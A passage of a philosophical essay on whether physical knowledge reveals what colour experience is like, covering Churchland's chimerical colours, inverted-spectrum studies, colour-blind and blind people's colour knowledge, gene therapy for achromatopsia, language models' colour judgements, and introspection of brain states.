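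Churchland (2007), in *Chimerical Colors*, a paper that first appeared in 2005, uses a simple form of the model. The retina has three types of cone, which respond best to long, medium and short wavelengths. Call their activity L, M and S, and let B be the brightness of the surroundings, all on a scale from 0 to 100. Further along, three kinds of cell compare these signals. Each rests at 50 and moves up or down depending on which side wins:

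- red–green = 50 + (L − M)/2
- yellow–blue = 50 + (L + M)/4 − S/2
- white–black = 50 + (L + M + S)/6 − B/2

High values stand for red, yellow and white, and low values for green, blue and black. Mid-grey is 50 on all three. If we work out every combination of values that light from ordinary surfaces can produce, and allow for how hard it is to push cells to their limits, we get a shape close to Munsell's spindle. The shape also has the right tilt, with yellow nearer to white than blue is, because a strong yellow excites two types of cone and a strong blue only one.

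In her room, Mary could work out from physiology alone that a person's brain states for colour form a lopsided spindle, and that the state tomatoes cause is far from the one grass causes. To conclude that the experiences are related in the same way, she must also assume that experiences resemble each other as the brain states do. Churchland makes a stronger assumption, which he calls tentative, that the experiences are identical to the patterns of brain activity.

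### Colours that no surface has

The spindle fills only part of the cube of values that the three kinds of cell could take. Churchland asked what it would be like to be in one of the unused corners, and described an easy way to find out. When someone stares at a coloured circle for about twenty seconds, the cells that the circle drives away from 50 gradually drift back towards 50. If she then looks at something else, the drift persists for a few seconds and shifts her response to the new colour. This is why people see a green afterimage on a grey wall after staring at something red.

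The following numbers are invented. Suppose a blue circle puts the yellow–blue cells at 10 and leaves the others at 50. After twenty seconds, the yellow–blue cells have crept up to 40, so they now respond 30 points too high. On a mid-grey surface they give 80 instead of 50, and she sees a yellow afterimage. On a deep black surface, which would normally give 50, 50 and 0, she gets

red–green 50, yellow–blue 80, white–black 0.

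The model predicts that she will experience a yellow as dark as the darkest black, which no surface could produce under normal conditions. According to the third equation, the white–black cells reach 0 only if all three types of cone are silent and the surroundings are as bright as possible. But if the cones are silent, the other two equations both give 50. Churchland warns that she may take this yellow for an unfamiliar kind of brown.

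She can get an impossible orange in a similar way. Suppose an orange surface gives 75 on both red–green and yellow–blue, and staring at a greenish blue has added 20 to each. The orange then gives 95 on both. For a surface to give 95 on red–green, L must exceed M by 90, so L and M add up to at most 110 and yellow–blue is at most 77.5. The model therefore predicts an orange more intense than any surface she has seen, which Churchland calls hyperbolic orange. If she stares at red and then looks at white, she should see a green as bright as white that seems to glow like a coloured bulb.

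Some of his predictions are surprisingly detailed. A person can see an impossibly dark blue by staring at yellow and then looking at black, or by staring at white and then at blue. The two afterimages should start out much the same but fade differently, because different cells are recovering. The one on black should lose its blueness and stay dark, while the one on blue should lose its darkness and stay blue.

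The evidence for these predictions is mostly informal. In *Neurophilosophy at Work*, Churchland reports that he tried 280 of the 2,809 possible pairings of 53 colours to stare at with the same 53 as backgrounds, and found the predictions strikingly accurate. He also printed colour plates so that readers could try the impossible colours. But he knew what he was supposed to see, and he tells readers to resist the temptation to judge the dark afterimages slightly brighter than the black around them. Reports from readers who follow that advice are not very independent evidence. A better test would have people who don't know the theory match their afterimages to samples.

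The model also implies that some experiences are impossible. The red–green cells can't be above and below 50 at once, so nobody should see a reddish green. Yet *"Impossible" Colors*, a Scientific American article by two vision researchers, reports that people can be made to see reddish green and yellowish blue. If so, Mary would have been wrong to rule these experiences out using Churchland's equations, though she would presumably have had a better model.

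### What the prediction gives someone who has not had the experience

Churchland offers the chimerical colours as a counterexample to the claim that no physical theory can predict the qualitative character of experience. His predictions are about character in an ordinary sense. He tells readers to expect a colour that is as dark as black but more like blue than any other hue, which many of them would have said beforehand was impossible.

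However, readers understand the prediction because they have seen black and blue. Someone who had seen neither would learn only how the new experience relates to others she had never had. Churchland's reader is like Hume's man, except that the new colour lies beyond the familiar ones instead of between them. She starts from colours she has experienced and uses the neuroscience to work out how far the new one differs from them and in which direction.

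Mandik tried to use the case against the intuition about Mary. He imagines Larry, who has seen all the usual colours but has never heard of the theory, and Hyperbolic Mary, who has also seen many colours and knows all the physical facts, including the theory. When they first see hyperbolic orange, Larry will be more surprised than she is. Mandik argues that if we can't expect Larry to predict that such a colour could exist, we shouldn't trust our intuitions about what Mary could know.

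Alter concedes that Mandik may be right about this. But the knowledge argument is about deduction, and Mandik gives no reason to think that Hyperbolic Mary could deduce what hyperbolic orange is like from physical information alone. It also matters that Mandik lets her see ordinary colours first. If she had only ever seen greys, she would still have known from the theory that such a state was possible, and she might still have been unsurprised that she could enter it, but she would have had no experience of ordinary orange to extrapolate from.

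Havrilla (2013), in *Complementing Churchland's Novel Strategy*, argues that the successful predictions may show only that the model is a good candidate for an explanation. He thinks Churchland would do better to treat the afterimages as interventions, where someone changes the state of the cells and the experience changes as the theory predicts. This would make it more certain that the cells matter to the experience, but it wouldn't decide between Churchland's claim that the experience is identical to the state of the cells and a dualist law linking the two, which would predict the same afterimages.

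### Could red and green change places?

In a blog post about Churchland's work, Conscious Entities (2011) grants that Churchland might one day read people's experiences from brain scans in such detail that they confirm everything he tells them. He still wouldn't know whether what he experiences as red is what they experience as blue. This is a version of the inverted spectrum, which goes back to John Locke. A tomato might look to one person the way grass looks to another, and vice versa, even though both learned to call tomatoes "red" and grass "green".

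Inversion directly challenges the idea that position in a similarity space fixes what an experience is like. If all the colours could change places without changing any of the distances between them, even the complete set of distances would not determine which colour was which.

The philosopher C. L. Hardin and others argue that colour space is too irregular for two such colours as blue and yellow to be swapped unnoticed. If they changed places for someone, a lemon would look to him the way a deep blue looks to others, so he would call lemons dark, and people would notice. Yellow also turns brown when it darkens, and brown seems to be a different colour, while a dark blue is still plainly blue. Red and green are harder to tell apart by such signs. Churchland remarks that they don't differ in brightness as yellow and blue do, though people do describe red as warm and green as cool.

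In Churchland's equations, in fact, red and green are perfectly symmetrical. L and M appear in the second and third equations only as a sum, so exchanging them changes nothing there. In the first equation, exchanging them turns 80 into 20, and every colour moves to its mirror image across the plane that separates the reds from the greens. All the distances stay the same. If real colour vision were exactly like this, two people who differed by such an exchange would agree about every similarity. (Exchanging yellow with blue *and* white with black also preserves the distances, but then snow would look black.)

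Real colour vision is less regular, and Hardin may be right that any exchange of our colours would be detectable. The usual reply is that a creature could still have a symmetrical colour space. Two colours in mirror-image positions would then have exactly the same pattern of relations to the rest, yet the creature could see that they were different. The pattern would therefore not determine which of the two it was seeing. If such a creature is possible, position in a similarity space doesn't in general determine the character of an experience, even if no two human colours share a position in this way.

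Someone who believes that position does fix character could reply that the creature's map is incomplete, because its colours might also have links to moods, tastes or sounds that break the symmetry. But one can always imagine a simpler creature without such links. Another reply is that the creature is impossible, since nothing would make one of its two colours red and the other green. This is consistent, but it assumes what the example was meant to test. If physics describes only structure, as proponents of the argument from structure claim, Mary has the same difficulty with the creature, because its physics may be symmetrical too.

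### Matching colour spaces without labels

Researchers can test whether human colour space has such a symmetry. The usual way to compare two people's colour spaces assumes that one person's experience of a red card corresponds to the other's experience of the same card, and then checks whether the distances agree. The inverted spectrum puts that assumption in doubt. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, compared colour spaces without assuming this correspondence.

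Their method finds the best match between two sets of points using only the distances within each set. As an invented example, suppose that one person's experiences *a* and *b* are 2 apart, *b* and *c* are 5 apart, and *a* and *c* are 6 apart. Another person's experiences *x* and *y* are 6 apart, *y* and *z* are 2 apart, and *x* and *z* are 5 apart. The only match that preserves all three distances pairs *a* with *y*, *b* with *z*, and *c* with *x*. But if *a* and *c* were 5 apart, and *x* and *y* were too, pairing *a* with *z* and *b* with *y* would also preserve every distance, so the distances would no longer determine a single match.

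Kawakita and colleagues used 93 colours. They collected judgements online from 426 people with ordinary colour vision and 257 who said they were colour-blind, most of them probably with a red–green deficiency, and checked this with a modified version of a standard test. There are 4,371 possible pairs, counting each colour paired with itself, and nobody judged more than 162 of them. The researchers therefore pooled the answers of groups of 128 people and estimated one colour space for each group. They compared twenty random pairings of groups, and only after the computer had found a match did they look at which colours it had put together. The average results were:

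| Groups compared | Correct colour is the best match | Correct colour in the best three | Correct colour in the best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both with ordinary colour vision | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Both colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| One of each | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

Many of the 93 colours are close to one another, so it isn't surprising that the best match was often wrong but nearly right. The failure to match ordinary and colour-blind groups is more striking, because their spaces look fairly similar by the usual method. In the pairing that the researchers describe in detail, the correlation between the two sets of distances was 0.66, compared with 0.88 between two groups with ordinary vision. The researchers think the match probably failed because reds and greens lie close together for the colour-blind groups.

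These results give Hardin some support. If red and green were perfectly symmetrical in people's judgements, the computer would have been as likely to match red with green as red with red. It found the ordinary match far more often than chance would predict, so the pooled judgements seem to be irregular enough to tell the two apart. But the researchers acknowledge that people's similarity judgements could also reflect what they know about colours and colour words, so some of the irregularity may not come from the experiences themselves.

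The study does not show that any two people see colours alike. Each of the first comparisons used two groups drawn at random from the same population. If one person in ten saw red and green swapped, about a tenth of each group would be such people, the pooled spaces would still be much the same, and the computer would match them. The researchers say in a University of Tokyo press release that "we could not say anything about individual differences." They estimate that comparing individuals would require more than 4,000 judgements from each person.

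Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) describes a related study that found nearly the same pattern of colour similarities in children and adults in Japan and in children in China. The pattern is therefore less likely to depend on one language or on many years of schooling. But this study, too, is about the relations between colours.

Kawakita and colleagues treat matching structure as necessary but not sufficient for having the same experiences, so even a perfect match between two individuals would not prove that their experiences are the same. They point out that the colour judgements of large language models also align with those of people with ordinary vision, without concluding that the models see colours. The philosopher Keith Allen makes a similar point in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, a reply to press coverage that took the research as strong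 evidence that people share the same colour experiences. He argues that if one person sees red differently from another, she may see every other colour differently as well, so that all the relations between colours stay the same. His objection applies more to the coverage than to the paper, though the press release does refer to the "key idea of qualia as structure". If an experience were nothing more than its place in a structure, matching structures would be sufficient for having the same experiences.

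We may learn more from a mismatch. The researchers hold that people whose colour spaces really differ must have different experiences. This conclusion also needs some caution, since two people might have the same experiences but judge them by different standards. But if the colour-blind groups' judgements do reflect how things look to them, someone with ordinary vision can learn from their map that a red and a green that look very different to her look much alike to them. She has then learned something about the character of experiences she has never had, though she still can't tell from the distances whether both colours look to them like her red, like her green, or like neither.

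## People and language models that learned about colour without seeing it

The Norwegian vision scientist Knut Nordby saw no colours but knew a great deal about colour vision, though no one has ever known everything physical about it. Besides the three types of cone, ordinary eyes have rods, which work in dim light and can't distinguish colours. Nordby was a complete achromat, meaning he had no cones, or too few to measurably affect his vision. He saw only black, white and greys. Red looked to him like a very dark grey, nearly black, and yellow like a rather light one.

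Nordby wrote in *Vision in a Complete Achromat* that he had a thorough theoretical knowledge of the physics of colour and of how the receptors in the eye work, and that he had learned from the history of art what people have taken colours to mean. He said none of this could help him "to understand the true nature of colours".

He could still identify some colours indirectly. As a child he memorised the colours of his clothes and worked out rules for other things, such as that very dark glass was usually cobalt blue and slightly lighter glass bottle green. When he was about 14, he looked at a tablecloth through a red plastic salad bowl and noticed that its pattern turned nearly white. He thought he might be able to work out the colour of anything by looking through a few different filters. He imagined mounting strips of filter on his glasses so that he would no longer have to ask, but he never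 tried it. If it had worked, he would have had something close to the ability to label colours, which Feigl thought was all that a blind person lacked. He probably still would not have known how red looks.

Nordby was careful about what he claimed to see. While two colleagues were measuring his vision, he began to suspect that he could tell some hues apart, perhaps because the lenses focused them at slightly different distances. They tested this at once. He tried every trick he could think of, while his colleagues made mock changes to throw him off, and by the end of the day he had done no better than chance. A few other achromats had shown him that they could read the hidden numbers in tests for colour blindness, and they thought this meant they had a trace of colour vision. They were tilting the page and noticing which inks were glossier, and they couldn't read the numbers if he covered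 the page with a shiny transparent sheet.

Nordby's testimony supports the view that existing science isn't enough to teach someone what colours look like. Dennett could reply that Nordby knew only a tiny part of what Mary knows. Their cases also differ because Mary is supposed to see red and realise that she could not have worked out what it looks like. Nordby never experienced red, so he had nothing to compare with anything he might have imagined. If he had imagined it correctly, it isn't clear how he would have known.

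Inferring what it is like to see without colour seems easier, since most people have seen black-and-white films. Nordby offered these as a first approximation to his own vision, but said one must also allow for his poor acuity and for how easily light dazzled him. Someone who has seen colours may still be a bad guide to what it is like never to have seen any. An artist who lost his colour vision after a concussion said that things looked "dirty" to him, and Nordby had never experienced anything like that.

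### What blind people know about colour

In a National Eye Institute press release (2021), the neuroscientist Marina Bedny described a common intuition, which she traced to John Locke, that a blind person could learn the arbitrary facts that marigolds are yellow and tomatoes are red but could not understand colour in any depth. Her group at Johns Hopkins University has tested this intuition with people blind from birth.

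Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, compared 20 blind and 19 sighted people. They asked for the usual colours of 54 kinds of object, and the blind participants agreed with one another much less than the sighted ones did. They also asked how likely it was that two objects of the same kind, picked at random, would have the same colour. Both groups thought that two lemons probably would and two cars probably wouldn't. Both groups thought that two stop signs would, although stop signs are manufactured too. People seem to reason that a natural object's colour depends on what kind of thing it is, while a manufacturer can choose any colour unless the colour has a function.

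The results were nearly the same when the researchers asked about invented objects, whose colours nobody could have heard of. This is good evidence that the blind participants weren't just repeating facts. The only clear difference in this part of the study was that, for real objects, the blind group distinguished a little less sharply between natural things and things like cars.

People can reason well about colour and still get the colour wrong. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) describes a blind participant who said that polar bears were black because this would help them absorb heat and stay warm. Someone who had only Mary's lectures on biology might infer the same. In the same line of research, all the sighted participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white, but only about half of the blind participants did. Most blind people know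 that school buses are yellow, which they can only have learned by being told.

Other studies have found gaps in blind people's knowledge that have little to do with how anything looks in Nagel's sense. In a 2019 study by Bedny's group, 20 blind and 20 sighted people sorted and ranked animals by their appearance. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, both groups judged elephants larger than cows, but only the sighted group judged bears larger than cows. The size of a bear is easy to put into words, so the blind participants had presumably not come across it. Some of their mistakes about colour probably have the same cause, and those mistakes are not evidence that language can't convey the facts. The same paper describes an older study in which most of the blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but didn't use colour when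 sorting them.

Many blind people also know some of the similarities between colours, such as that red is closer to orange than to green, and, as *Consensus Paper* notes, they know that colours form a circle. They share some of the links that people make between colours and the other senses, too. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people who had been blind from an early age also think of red as heavier than yellow, although less strongly than sighted people do. If someone can learn that red is heavy without having seen it, knowing this is hardly a sign of knowing how red looks. So Nagel was probably right to dismiss the remark that red is like the sound of a trumpet as a way of telling blind people what red looks like.

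It is less clear how blind people learn such things. They might remember what others have said about each object, or work out its appearance from what it is for. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues tested the second idea in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025). They asked 19 people blind from birth and 59 sighted people how many colours various manufactured objects were likely to have. The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and mild painkillers. In each pair, having many colours helped only one of the objects serve its purpose.

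Both groups gave that object more colours, by the same margin. The researchers also measured how closely each person's ranking of the objects matched the average ranking of a separate sighted group, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The average was 0.72 for sighted people and 0.59 for blind people. The two groups gave different kinds of explanations. A sighted participant said of fairy tale books that "the ones we own are colorful", while a blind participant said that colours "grab a kid's attention".

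Locke's view therefore seems wrong if it is about understanding what colours do and why things have them. But it isn't clear how any of these tests could show that a blind person knows how yellow looks. Feigl's Martian would have passed all of them. Even if a blind participant described yellow perfectly, she might have learned the words from people who could see.

### Seeing a new kind of colour

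Some people with Nordby's condition have now had gene therapy, which gives the cones a working copy of the faulty gene. McKyton, Marks Ohana and colleagues studied three adults and a seven-year-old child in *Seeing color following gene augmentation therapy in achromatopsia* (2023). Each had received the treatment in only one eye, so the researchers could compare that eye with the untreated one.

Standard clinical tests found no colour vision in the treated eyes, but the patients said something had changed. Ayelet McKyton told DeMarco in *Restoring color vision with gene therapy* that one patient sent her a photo of a bedspread with red flowers, said that it "looks glowing", and then asked what colour it was. Another said that red seemed to be on a different level from the rest of the screen, "like a different dimension".

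McKyton's team designed new tests to find out what lay behind these descriptions. In one, they hid a coloured stripe among grey stripes of various shades, so that the patients could not find it by its lightness. All four patients could find a red stripe with the treated eye, but not with the untreated one. Two could find only red, one could also find yellow, and one could also find yellow and cyan. In another test, the patients had to spot a red circle among grey ones. People with ordinary vision do this at once, however many grey circles there are, but the patients had to search, and took longer when there were more. The team concluded that the patients could perceive colour, but in a very limited way that differs from how sighted people perceive it.

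The researchers had also predicted that red would look lighter if the patients' cones now worked. Rods barely respond to red light, which is why red things look nearly black to achromats. Red did look lighter to the child, but the three adults judged lightness with their treated eyes much as before. The team correctly expected red to be the colour that changed, but was wrong about how it would change for most of the patients. Nothing about the wavelengths to which cones respond suggests that red would glow or seem to be on another level.

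The patient with the bedspread was in much the same position as Marianna with her coloured slides. The patient was having a new experience and didn't know which colour it was until somebody told her. This somewhat supports Nida-Rümelin's view that Mary makes two advances rather than one, but nothing stronger, because the patient was not a vision scientist. With Nordby's knowledge, she might have guessed that the glowing thing was red.

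It is also uncertain whether the glow is an experience of colour in the ordinary sense. McKyton hopes to scan patients' brains while they see it, to find out whether the areas that normally process colour are active. These areas may not have developed properly. Michael Hoffmann's group scanned 17 people with achromatopsia and found that the part of the visual cortex that normally receives signals from the centre of the retina was inactive. Hoffmann said this area looks like the cortex of people born blind.

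Younger patients might do better. *A demonstration of cone function plasticity after gene therapy in achromatopsia* describes four treated children aged 10 to 15, two of whom showed strong evidence of new cone signals in the visual cortex. But *Gene Therapy for Achromatopsia* summarises a larger trial in which only six of 23 participants showed a positive response in colour vision, and *Current clinical applications of AAV-mediated gene therapy* reports no consistent sign that the treatment worked.

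An extra type of cone also isn't enough to infer that someone sees colours nobody else does. Some women have four types of cone because they carry two versions of a gene for one of them. *What we can learn from nature to restore human vision* explains that most of these women don't have richer colour vision, probably because their brains never learn to compare the extra signal with the others. So the physiologists who discovered the extra cone in Jackson's Fred were right to trace its effects all the way to how he sorted the tomatoes.

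*Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale* (Fong and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that gave people with ordinary colour vision a signal their eyes had never sent before. Any natural light that stimulates the medium-wavelength cones also stimulates at least one of the other types, because their ranges of sensitivity overlap. The researchers mapped the cones in a small patch of each person's retina, tracked the eye's movements, and used a laser to aim tiny doses of light at the medium-wavelength cones alone. They called the resulting colour "olo". The five participants, some of whom had co-written the paper, described it as a blue-green more saturated than any they had seen. They had to dilute it with white before they could match it with the most saturated ordinary light.

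Theory had predicted a colour outside the normal range, and this was a better test than Churchland's afterimages because the participants had to match olo to a light instead of only describing it. Churchland's simple equations get the hue wrong, however. If the medium-wavelength cones are at 100 and the others are at 0, the equations give

red–green 0, yellow–blue 75.

The predicted colour was the most extreme green possible, with a tinge of yellow, but people saw a green with a tinge of blue. Perhaps a better model would have predicted the blue tinge. Some of the laser light also reached neighbouring cones, so the signal wasn't exactly what the researchers intended. In any case, everyone in the experiment had already seen many blue-greens. Like Churchland's readers, they could take a familiar colour and imagine a more intense version of it, which Nordby could not have done.

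### Language models

A language model trained only on text has no senses, but its training text contains far more about colour than any blind person has heard. Studies from 2021 and 2022 found that such models could name the colours of common objects and reproduce part of the map of colour similarities. In 2024 Marjieh and colleagues found that models could also predict how people judge tastes, consonants, and the pitch, loudness and timbre of sounds.

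In *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language*, Lee and Lim (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion and compared the models to Mary. They gave each model 50 examples sorted into two groups, without stating the rule, and asked it to sort new ones. One group might contain words that rhymed, sentences that ended in "ly", or sentences with a stray capital letter. Six text-only models of the time averaged between 45% and 60% over ten such tasks, where guessing would give 50%. More examples made little difference, and step-by-step reasoning often made the results worse. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained on images as well as text, did much better, though Lee and Lim couldn't explain why.

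These results are now mainly of historical interest, and they were never very strong evidence about Mary. A blind person who reads Braille can easily tell whether a sentence ends in "ly", so the models can't have failed just because they had never seen letters. A more likely reason is that language models usually process text in chunks of several letters, which makes it harder for them to detect how words are spelled.

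Hauptman and colleagues made a more useful comparison by asking GPT-4 the same questions about books and sweets that they had asked people. Like the people, GPT-4 assigned more colours to objects whose colour helps them do their job. Its rankings matched individual people's rankings less well (an average of 0.5 for both blind and sighted participants) than people's rankings matched one another's. Some of its answers were strange, such as its very high estimate for scrapbooking tape.

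The researchers also measured how much more colourful each model or group judged one object in a pair to be than the other. GPT-4's judgements agreed with those of the blind participants (0.60) about as well as the blind and sighted participants' judgements agreed with each other (0.51). Their agreement with the sighted participants' judgements was only 0.23, which could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 and the blind participants may have given similar answers because both had learned about these objects from language, while the sighted participants could also remember what the objects looked like. But 30 pairs are too few to draw firm conclusions from.

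GPT-4's explanations are a warning about how to interpret such answers. Asked about instruction manuals, it began "Most I've seen usually have a base color". A sighted participant's remark that manuals weren't very colourful "from my experience" was evidence about how he had reached his answer. GPT-4 had seen no manuals, and was presumably using a phrase that is common in the text it learned from. (Whether models can report accurately on their own activations is a separate question.)

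Some language models also make a mistake about colour that blind people don't seem to make. People rarely write that a banana is yellow, but they do mention it when one is green. Hauptman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan in which this led some smaller models to give green as the colour of bananas. Larger models mostly give the same colours as sighted people, even for unusual animals such as axolotls, which GPT-4 describes as pink. Blind people encounter much less language than these models are trained on, so they have more reason to rely on inferences about what a colour is for.

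It is less clear how much training on images helps. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (2025), Xu and colleagues compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's. The models came closest to people on features unrelated to the senses, such as how emotional a word is. They matched people less well on sensory features and least well on features related to bodily action. Models also trained on images came closer to people on visual features. But Marjieh and colleagues had found that training on images gave GPT-4 no particular advantage in judgements about vision.

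There is also some doubt about which models count as text-only. Hauptman and colleagues describe their version of GPT-4 as trained exclusively on text, but Lee and Lim left GPT-4 out of their main comparison because they understood that OpenAI had trained it with images in mind. If Lee and Lim were right, some of GPT-4's information about the colours of books may come from pictures, so its answers are weaker evidence of what anyone could learn from words alone.

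Even a model that had certainly never processed an image would differ from Mary in a more important way, because it would have learned from text written mostly by people who can see. Blind people also learn about colour from conversations with sighted people. Correct answers from either are evidence of how much sighted people have put into words, including which colours are alike and what they are used for, but not evidence that anyone could deduce these things from physics. A closer test would use a model trained on the physics and physiology of vision, with every description of how colours look removed from the text. If the model worked out that orange looks more like red than like green, it would have done so without sighted people's descriptions, which no blind participant has had to do.

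That test also wouldn't settle whether Mary knows how red looks. A model that passed would have shown that it could predict relations between colours, which many who accept the knowledge argument already think Mary can do. If the model failed, a physicalist could blame the physiology, which is still far from complete, as Dennett could in Nordby's case.

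## Inferring one's own state from signals of the body and brain

Feigl's autocerebroscope would let a person watch her own brain while she has an experience. In *The "Mental" and the "Physical"* (1967), a reissue of his 1958 essay, he describes someone who attends to her growing anger, or to a tune, while a screen shows a magnified picture of the nerve currents in her brain. He modeled the device on the fluoroscope, an X-ray machine that let people watch their own hearts beat. If experiences correspond to brain processes as closely as he expected, she will see the pattern on the screen swell as her anger grows.

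Feigl pointed out that she would be comparing two sets of experiences. She hears the tune, and a moment later she sees the pattern that her brain's response to it has produced on the screen. He thought regularities of this kind would be the most direct evidence anyone could have that experiences are brain processes. But he admitted that they would fit equally well with the view that the two are distinct and always occur together. A deaf person could not find these regularities, because she would see the patterns change but have no sounds to match them with.

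### When the display and the report disagree

Paul Meehl, a psychologist who worked with Feigl at Minnesota, took up the device in *The Compleat Autocerebroscopist* (1966) and asked what a person should believe if the display conflicted with her report. Suppose one pattern has always accompanied reports of red and another reports of green. She then looks at a patch and sincerely says it looks green to her, but sees the red pattern on the screen.

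The machine may be broken, or the supposed law linking patterns with colours may have exceptions. She may also have used the wrong word, as people do when they say "left" and mean "right". She could check these explanations by trying a second machine, testing other people, and scanning the parts of her brain that produce her words. The difficult possibility is that the patch looks red to her and she is mistaken about how it looks.

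The display might give her a reason to doubt one of her reports, but only if people's reports are usually right, because scientists learned what the patterns mean by matching them with those reports. Similarly, a shopkeeper who calibrates his scales with a set of brass weights may later use the scales to discover that one of the weights is wrong, but he couldn't use them to discover that all the weights had been wrong from the start.

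Trujillo imagines a more ambitious device, a "qualiascope", which lets an observer experience what the subject is experiencing. If the observer sees red while the subject reports green, Trujillo concludes that the subject is lying. That conclusion seems hasty, because the subject may have learned the colour words the wrong way round, or the device may turn one person's green into another's red. Trujillo acknowledges that the qualiascope can seem only to postpone the problem of other minds, because someone eventually has to rely on a verbal report.

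### Introspecting a brain state

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), someone who examines readouts of her own brain activity learns about her mind in the same way she learns about other people's. Introspection, by contrast, is supposed to be a way of learning about one's own current states that nobody else can use. Churchland claims that a person with enough training could introspect her brain states directly, without readouts.

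Feigl had already suggested something similar. He imagined that a finished science could describe every possible human brain state with a short list of numbers, and that adults taught a child these lists instead of words for feelings. The child would say "17-9-6-53-12" when other people would say that they felt tense and impatient, apprehensive but hopeful. She wouldn't know at first that she was speaking the language of neurophysiology. If she became a scientist, she could connect her old vocabulary with everything else known about the brain. Feigl added that she could never have learned from introspection alone where in the brain these states were or how they were connected.

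Churchland thinks adults could learn to do this too, an idea he traces to Paul Feyerabend and Richard Rorty. He thinks a person trained in neuroscience might notice the dopamine levels in her limbic system, just as a trained musician hears the notes in a chord. He says this would feel exactly the same as ordinary introspection, because she would be introspecting the same states with different concepts.

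*The Introspectibility of Brain States as Such* (Mandik, 2006) explains what "directly" means here. Someone who puts a finger in a cup of coffee feels that it is hot, while someone who sees steam usually infers it. On Churchland's view, a judgement is direct when it is automatic, so a person who has learned to think "hot" at the sight of steam, without inferring it, sees that the coffee is hot. Likewise, someone who has learned to think "activity in area V5" automatically whenever she has a sensation of motion introspects the activity of that part of her visual cortex. Mandik compares this to changing the marks on a mercury thermometer from degrees to millimetres. The column then measures its own height instead of the temperature of the room, although the mercury itself has not changed.

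Sydney Shoemaker questioned in *Churchland on Reduction, Qualia, and Introspection* (1985) whether a trained awareness of one's dopamine levels would be genuinely introspective, though he didn't dispute that people might learn to report those levels in a way that resembled introspection. An experienced doctor, for instance, may look at a rash and think "measles" without any conscious reasoning, but he sees the rash, not the virus. Perhaps Churchland's trained person likewise introspects only her sensation and names the accompanying brain state out of habit.

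Churchland can fairly reply that on his view the sensation is the brain state, whereas the rash is distinct from the virus. But then the trained person's reports can't be used to show that the sensation and the brain state are identical, because a dualist who had learned the same habit would make the same reports.

Training also doesn't remove the need to be in the state. Churchland proposes a test for Mary in which experimenters make certain neurons in her visual system fire at 90 hertz, the rate a tomato would cause, and see whether she can identify the rate by introspection alone. She might pass the first time by noticing that the state was new to her and guessing that tomatoes cause it. If she kept passing with other new states, as he thinks possible, that would be some evidence that she had imagined them correctly in advance. But each time she would be identifying an experience she was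 already having.

### Adrenaline and false heartbeats

People use signals from their bodies to decide what they feel. Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer (1962), in *Cognitive, Social, and Physiological Determinants of Emotional State*, proposed that an emotion consists of bodily arousal together with an explanation of it. They predicted that someone whose heart is pounding and who doesn't know why will look for a reason in his surroundings, and that the emotion he feels will depend on what he finds.

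They told 184 male students that they were testing how a vitamin affected vision, and injected them with either adrenaline or salt water. They told some of those who received adrenaline what it would really do, such as make their hands shake and their hearts pound. They told others nothing, and a third group that their feet would go numb and they would itch. Each student then waited with an actor posing as another participant. The actor either fooled around with paper planes and a hula hoop or grew furious over an insulting questionnaire. (The misinformed group met only the playful actor.)

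With the playful actor, students who had no correct explanation for their symptoms reported being happier than the informed students did. With the angry actor, the uninformed students behaved more angrily than the informed ones, though on average even they described themselves as more happy than irritated. The main weakness is the comparison with students injected with salt water. If unexplained arousal produces emotion, the uninformed students should have felt much more emotion than this group, but the differences were small and mostly not significant. After seeing the data, Schachter and Singer excluded students who had guessed that the injection was responsible for their symptoms, which gave clearer results.

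Two similar experiments in 1979 gave little support for the theory. Gary Marshall and Philip Zimbardo found that people given adrenaline and a cheerful companion became no happier than people given a placebo. Christina Maslach produced the arousal by hypnosis and found that people tended to dislike it, whatever mood their companion acted out. Schachter and Singer disputed both studies. In *The Schachter Theory of Emotion* (1983), Rainer Reisenzein reviewed two decades of research and found no convincing evidence that emotions require arousal. He found good support only for the narrower claim that arousal from another source can intensify an emotion when people mistake the cause of the arousal.

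Stuart Valins (1966), in *Cognitive Effects of False Heart-Rate Feedback*, used false feedback instead of a drug. He showed male students ten slides of semi-nude women while playing recorded sounds that they believed were their own heartbeats. The sounds changed speed markedly during half the slides. The students rated the women in those slides as more attractive, and chose more of those pictures when he offered them some to keep. A control group who heard the same sounds but didn't think they were heartbeats showed no such preference.

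Later experimenters often reproduced this effect on ratings but disagreed about its cause. The students may have concluded that they must like a picture that made their hearts race, or they may have looked at it again to find out why and noticed things they liked. In 1971, John Barefoot and Ronald Straub found that the effect was weaker when people had too little time to look, which favours the second explanation. If that explanation is right, the false signal gave the students a mistaken belief about how they felt and also led them to look again, which made the belief truer. This is somewhat like MacKay's argument, in which believing a description of one's own brain changes the brain.

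In both experiments, the participants were deciding which familiar feeling they had, or how strongly they had it. They had all been happy, angry and attracted to people before. Someone might conclude from his pounding heart that he was angry, but he couldn't learn from it what anger was like if he had never been angry.

### Forecasting a feeling

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone can't learn through introspection alone that she will be depressed if her candidate loses an election. She can introspect on how she feels when she imagines the loss, but she then has to infer how she will feel if it happens.

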